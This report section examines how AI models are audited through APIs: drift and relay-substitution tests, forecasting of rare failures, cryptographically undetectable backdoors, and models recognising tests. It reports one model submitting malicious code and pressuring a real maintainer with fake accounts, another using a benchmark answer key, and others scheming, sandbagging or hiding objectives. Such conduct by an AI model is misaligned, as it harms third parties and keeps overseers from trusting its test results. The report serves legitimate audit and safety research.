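Chauvin and colleagues made monitoring cheaper by using the near-ties that cause random variation. At a temperature of zero, a model usually starts its reply to a given prompt with the same token every time. For a few prompts, which they call border inputs, two or more tokens are so close that the first token varies. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so these prompts are unusually sensitive. The procedure is:

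1. Send many very short random inputs three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Sample five of these inputs 50 times each to make a baseline.
3. At each later check, sample each of the five three times and compare the results with the baseline.

The comparison uses the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |old share − new share|

where the sum runs over the tokens. If two tokens each appeared half the time and one of them now always appears, TV is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. But an unchanged input of this kind will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. A single check of one input is therefore weak evidence. Chauvin and colleagues averaged over the inputs, and in live monitoring they counted a change only if the average stayed above 0.5 for at least four days after four or more days below it.

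The methods were compared on nine open models with small, known changes. Checking border inputs reached an AUC of 0.90 for telling changed models from unchanged ones, and doing so every hour would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 at $67 a year, but only 0.61 on the smaller budget.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so the results are weak evidence of how often leading models change. The method can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may not matter to users, so after an alarm the tester should rerun the matched questions to find out whether performance changed.

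A tester who cares most about one kind of behaviour, such as toxicity, can use the method in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025). It scores old and new replies for that behaviour and tracks the evidence as the money of an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets that the scores have changed. If they have not, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore check after every batch and report a change once the total reaches $20, without raising the false-alarm rate. The tester can also set how large a change to tolerate. The method needed hundreds of prompts to detect changes in small open models.

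### Audits of relays

To audit relays with KBF, their test based on facts near the edge of a model's knowledge, Fang and colleagues first repeat the recorded questions on the official API and measure how often it disagrees with its earlier answers. From this they calculate p₀, a cautious upper limit on the normal rate of disagreement. If a relay gives k mismatches in n answers, they flag it when

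Pr(X ≥ k) < 0.05, where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

Fang and colleagues flag a relay if a genuine endpoint with disagreement rate p₀ would produce as many mismatches as the relay did less than 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with itself on 1.3% of the questions, but on one relay the mismatch rate was 43.8%. In a field audit of 28 endpoints on six platforms, they flagged seven, six of which were supposed to be Claude models. They do not claim to know the cause. Once the questions exist, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

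Fang and colleagues also tested honest endpoints with different role instructions, temperatures and supporting documents. In 30 trials, KBF raised no false alarms and Model Equality Testing raised 29. *AgentProv* (2026) found a similar contrast on nine commercial endpoints. Its own test, based on which tools a model chooses, accepted seven as genuine, compared with two for the rank-based test and one for Model Equality Testing. Outsiders don't know how these endpoints were configured. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that honest providers also change outputs through undocumented settings and default instructions, so a mismatch with one reference does not prove substitution.

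Whether an alarm triggered by a hidden instruction counts as false depends on what the tester wants to know. The instruction can change the result of an OOD test even though the model is the same. Model Equality Testing is therefore more useful for checking that two runs used the same conditions, and KBF for checking which model answered.

A single audit cannot show that a relay will stay reliable. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten others for answering differently from the official APIs. When they retested 35 relay-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests, so they either added hidden text or counted tokens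 differently. Testers who can use the official API should therefore avoid relays.

### Which methods need a trusted reference?

| Method | What the tester compares the endpoint with | Trusted reference needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, to check for substitution | Released weights or another trusted source | Yes |
| Model Equality Testing, to check for change | The endpoint's own earlier replies | No |
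| Rank-based test | A local copy of the model | Yes |
| Border inputs | The endpoint's own earlier replies | No |
| Richter and colleagues' test | Replies from an earlier version | No, if the tester saved them |
| KBF | The official API | Yes |

Outsiders have no independent copy of a closed model to compare with the one served by its developer's API. They can detect changes to the endpoint after their first measurement, but they can't tell whether it was serving the advertised model at that time.

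### What access terms take away

Some of these checks depend on information that a provider can withhold, such as log-probabilities. Where an API returns them, tracking them every hour would cost $0.14 a year for GPT-4.1, compared with $2.20 for border inputs, according to Chauvin. Chauvin and colleagues could not use border inputs for two OpenAI models on Amazon's service because the first token each model produced was part of its hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to tell whether a model misread an unfamiliar rule or made a mistake in applying it.

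Providers also retire old model versions, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the test. *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (2026) therefore treats its results as snapshots of performance, even though the APIs it used identify model versions.

Bo Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, shows how much of a study interface limits can remove. Chen tested whether the token counts that APIs report can identify models from the same family. He sent 30 texts to each model in 24 pairs and repeated this three times. A threshold set on the first 12 pairs classified all 12 correctly, so Chen applied it unchanged to the other 12.

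Chen had to leave out six of those 12 comparisons. Limits on requests per minute ruled out three, and the account's data policy ruled out another. For the other two, Google's API omitted the token counts, and one of these also hit the request limits. Only 346 of the 2,160 calls (16%) failed or lacked a count, but Chen required three nearly complete repeats for each pair. Among the six usable pairs, the method recognised only two of the four from the same family, but classified both unrelated pairs correctly.

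Chen recorded the missing comparisons as "uninformative" instead of "different". An OOD tester should likewise keep missing replies separate from wrong ones, but should not leave them out. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 500 unfamiliar questions, and the model answers the other 400 and gets 320 right. Its accuracy is 80% on the questions it answered. On all 500, it could be anywhere from 64%, if the model would have got every blocked question wrong, to 84%, if it would have got them all right. Reporting this range is especially important when the filter blocks more unfamiliar questions than familiar ones.

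### What to record

For others to be able to check or repeat a test, the tester should save the following for every call, including those that fail:

- the time, the provider, the endpoint, and both the model name requested and the name returned
- the complete prompt, with any instructions and examples the harness added
- every setting, including reasoning effort, output cap, temperature and any default the tester left unchanged
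- the full reply before any processing, with its stop reason and token counts
- errors, refusals, filter messages and repeated attempts.

The tester should also record the versions of the harness and the scoring program, the order in which the questions ran, and the results of checks for changes run before and after the test. If a service can pass requests to several providers, the tester should use only one and turn off automatic fallback, as Fang and colleagues did. The published record should leave out access keys and any test questions that must stay secret.

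Saved replies remain useful after the model is no longer available. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* stored every call so that others could recalculate its results without paying for new calls. Chen and colleagues published their saved replies from 2023, which allowed Narayanan and Kapoor to examine how GPT-4 had tested whether numbers were prime. Repeating the test still requires the provider to keep that version running.

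## Which weaknesses can testing through an API miss?

A test can miss a weakness even if the endpoint serves the right model and the tester saves every call. The failure may be too rare to appear in a few thousand questions, or someone may have hidden it. The model may also respond differently to a test than to a customer's request.

### Failures too rare to turn up

A model that answers 1,000 test questions without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, by the 3/n rule. At that rate, a service that answers a million similar questions a day would fail about 3,000 times daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a much smaller test.

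A prompt that gets a safe reply once may get an unsafe one on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of failure on each attempt the prompt's elicitation probability, p. Their method estimates how high p will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set:

1. Estimate p for every prompt in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
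3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, record n, where one prompt in n scores at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line to the scores against log n, extend it to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the result back to a probability.

On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 2.25 and then 1.69, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about 2% of the time.

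Most of the experiments measured how likely Claude models from 2024 were to reveal how to make dangerous substances. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

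A tester with only an API may struggle with the first step. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated p from the log-probabilities of a chosen reply, which many APIs don't provide. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would fail on more than half of attempts. But 100 replies will almost never reveal a prompt that fails once in 10,000 attempts, so sampling works only when some test prompts fail fairly often.

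The method also assumes that test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. Like the 3/n rule, it therefore doesn't carry over to unfamiliar inputs. The tester has to collect a sample of those inputs and then make a separate forecast.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's answer when the input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could build in a backdoor and sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval, such as different last digits in the amount requested.

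Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a black-box test can't be relied on to find such a backdoor. Their construction uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model gives a different answer only when the input carries a valid signature. To find such an input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which would take an infeasible amount of computing whatever search method they used.

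They also proved stronger results for two simple kinds of model, where even a tester who can see everything inside the model can't detect the backdoor:

| What the tester can see | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Any classifier | Nobody can forge the digital signatures |
| Everything, including weights and training data | Models built on random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves | Certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard |
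| Everything, including weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer | Finding a faint pattern in random data is hard |

The last two results don't cover large language models, which have many layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses cryptographic tools to extend this work to these models.

These proofs show what a dishonest developer could do, but they are not evidence that any company has done it. They also matter less for ordinary accuracy than they may seem to, because inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in normal data. Otherwise, the altered model would be easy to tell from an unaltered one. A customer who asks about an unusual lease will almost certainly never trigger the backdoor, and no cryptography hides ordinary OOD weaknesses from testers. The proofs do mean that a tester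 can't certify from a model's replies alone that nobody has planted a backdoor in it, however many tests it passes.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Test prompts come from a different distribution than real requests. They tend to be self-contained and have checkable answers, while real requests often refer to earlier emails and leave out relevant facts. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

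In 2025, researchers began to measure systematically whether models recognize that they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents. The same year, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goal). Anthropic reported that remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% of transcripts during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training.

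Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the first kind of measurement on 12 newer models. The method needs only an API:

1. Collect transcripts of tests and of real use. The study had 413 and 333.
2. Write questions that ask in different ways where a transcript came from, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong.
3. For each model, use a fifth of the transcripts to choose the set of up to five questions that works best.
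4. Ask the model those questions about every transcript, and score each transcript by the share of answers that call it a test.

Among the models from each of three companies, the newest had the highest AUC. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

Some of this success may come from clues that have little to do with testing. Chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of those from real use, and the rest were agent sessions. A rule that called every chat a test and every agent session real would therefore score 0.60. The writing style of the model in the transcript also mattered. Every judge model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues correct for part of this effect.

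The study measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is probably an upper limit on how often it does so unprompted. How often a model mentions being tested without being asked gives a lower limit. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic looked inside a model for signs that it recognised a test. Anthropic found them on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. These figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often models recognise a test without saying so. They suggest, however, that a tester who only reads the replies will miss some of these cases.

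### Does recognising a test change the result?

Recognising that it is being tested sometimes changes a model's results a great deal. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model misbehaved covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning.

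Vishwarupe and colleagues call the effect the evaluation differential:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often a behaviour occurs when a task looks like a test, and P_D is how often it occurs when the same task looks like ordinary use. ED is P_T minus P_D. In one invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a safety limit of 10%. If ED is −20 points, it schemes in 25% of real use.

To detect whether a model performs differently on test-like and ordinary prompts, the tester has to score the two kinds separately. With equal numbers of each, a model that always succeeds on test-like prompts and never on ordinary ones has the same average as a model that succeeds half the time on both.

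This applies to OOD tests too. A matched control removes the effect only if the familiar and unfamiliar questions look equally like a test, and a sum in base 9 probably looks more like one than a sum in base 10. A tester can check by writing every question in two styles, one like an exam and one like a customer's message. With invented results:

| Style | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | OOD gap |
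|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Customer's message | 91% | 75% | 16 points |

The exam would have hidden most of this weakness. That might not be because the model recognized the exam as a test, since customers' messages are also longer and messier. Either way, the second row is the better guide for a company that serves customers. If the model also recognizes the customer's message as a test, this design can't show whether recognition is the cause. Transcripts of real use are less likely to be recognized as tests, provided the customers have agreed to their use.

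### The Mythos 5 investigation

Asking a model what it would do takes less work than setting up a realistic task, but an investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows that the answer can be misleading.

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise: to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s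 incident* (2026).

The model had described its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, from just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
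3. In some runs, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns, while another program invented the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.
4. In other runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 separately judged, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its judgement that the attack was harmful therefore did not predict whether it would attack.

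Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The finding depends partly on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. That would be an OOD weakness in behaviour rather than accuracy. They had no access to the details of the training, so this explanation is a hypothesis. Whether or not it is right, questions about a task come from a different distribution than the task itself, so a good result on the questions can't replace a test of the task.

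The second part of the investigation put eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The rate was much lower for newer Anthropic models, at 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real.

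GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. It may have attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt, since in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) accept that this belief may explain some of its behaviour. They remain concerned because it kept taking forbidden actions, though less often, when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

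Much of this evidence came from the models' full reasoning, which AISI could read but ordinary customers usually can't. An outside tester who saw only the replies and actions could have found the mismatch between answers and behaviour, but not how often the reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test.

### Is access through an API enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than an API. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also study the model's internal workings, or train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents, code and training data, which show how the developer built the model and where to look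 for faults.

A 2025 exercise at Anthropic suggests that testing through an API can miss a hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with such an objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scores its replies. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed.

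That is one failure by one team, whose members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The exercise also gave the other teams both the weights and the training data, so it doesn't show how much each helped. A team that can search the training data may find documents about the hidden objective without looking inside the network.

*AuditBench* provides a larger comparison, with 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards one country's interests, and further training to stop it from confessing. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right:

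| Extra tool | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | Input without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with a helper | Prefill | 51.6% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | The model's internals | 22.3% |

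The three best tools were all black-box. Without a helper model to write varied prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often failed to use them. So how testers use their access can matter as much as what access they have.

Internal tools helped on some targets. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9% with an internal tool. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

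This is weaker support for API testing than it first appears. Commercial chat services usually put every prompt into the chat format, and some have withdrawn prefill. Their customers may be unable to use any of the three winning tools, leaving only ordinary chat, which scored 35.5%. The planted behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which may make them easier to find than faults that develop over a model's whole training. The black-box tools' largest gains came on models trained on written descriptions, which can reproduce those descriptions when they continue raw text.

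The case for deeper access is stronger for some kinds of concealment, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In an OOD test, sandbagging on the familiar questions would hide a weakness by shrinking the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions. AuditBench reports that, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging models.

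### The case for testing behaviour

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum an audit needs, because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself. Users receive only a model's replies. If a model gives wrong advice about a new tenancy law, that advice is harmful whatever the network computed internally, and an auditor can show that it is wrong without seeing the weights.

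The same paper goes too far when it claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the test uses the same version and settings that customers use, and if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does with customers. The Mythos 5 investigation gives good reason to doubt that some models meet the second condition.

Internal methods can fail too. In AuditBench, models that the honesty tool had altered often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. In another case, an internal tool correctly picked out features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on impossible coding problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. An internal signal can suggest which test to run, but the tester still has to check whether the behaviour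 occurs.

For detecting OOD weakness, access to the training data would probably help more than access to the weights. A tester could search the data for material similar to the test questions instead of estimating familiarity from dates and web counts, though even a thorough search can miss paraphrases. The double-blind evaluation of Gemini did not give AVERI access to the training data, so AVERI still had to judge the model by its replies.
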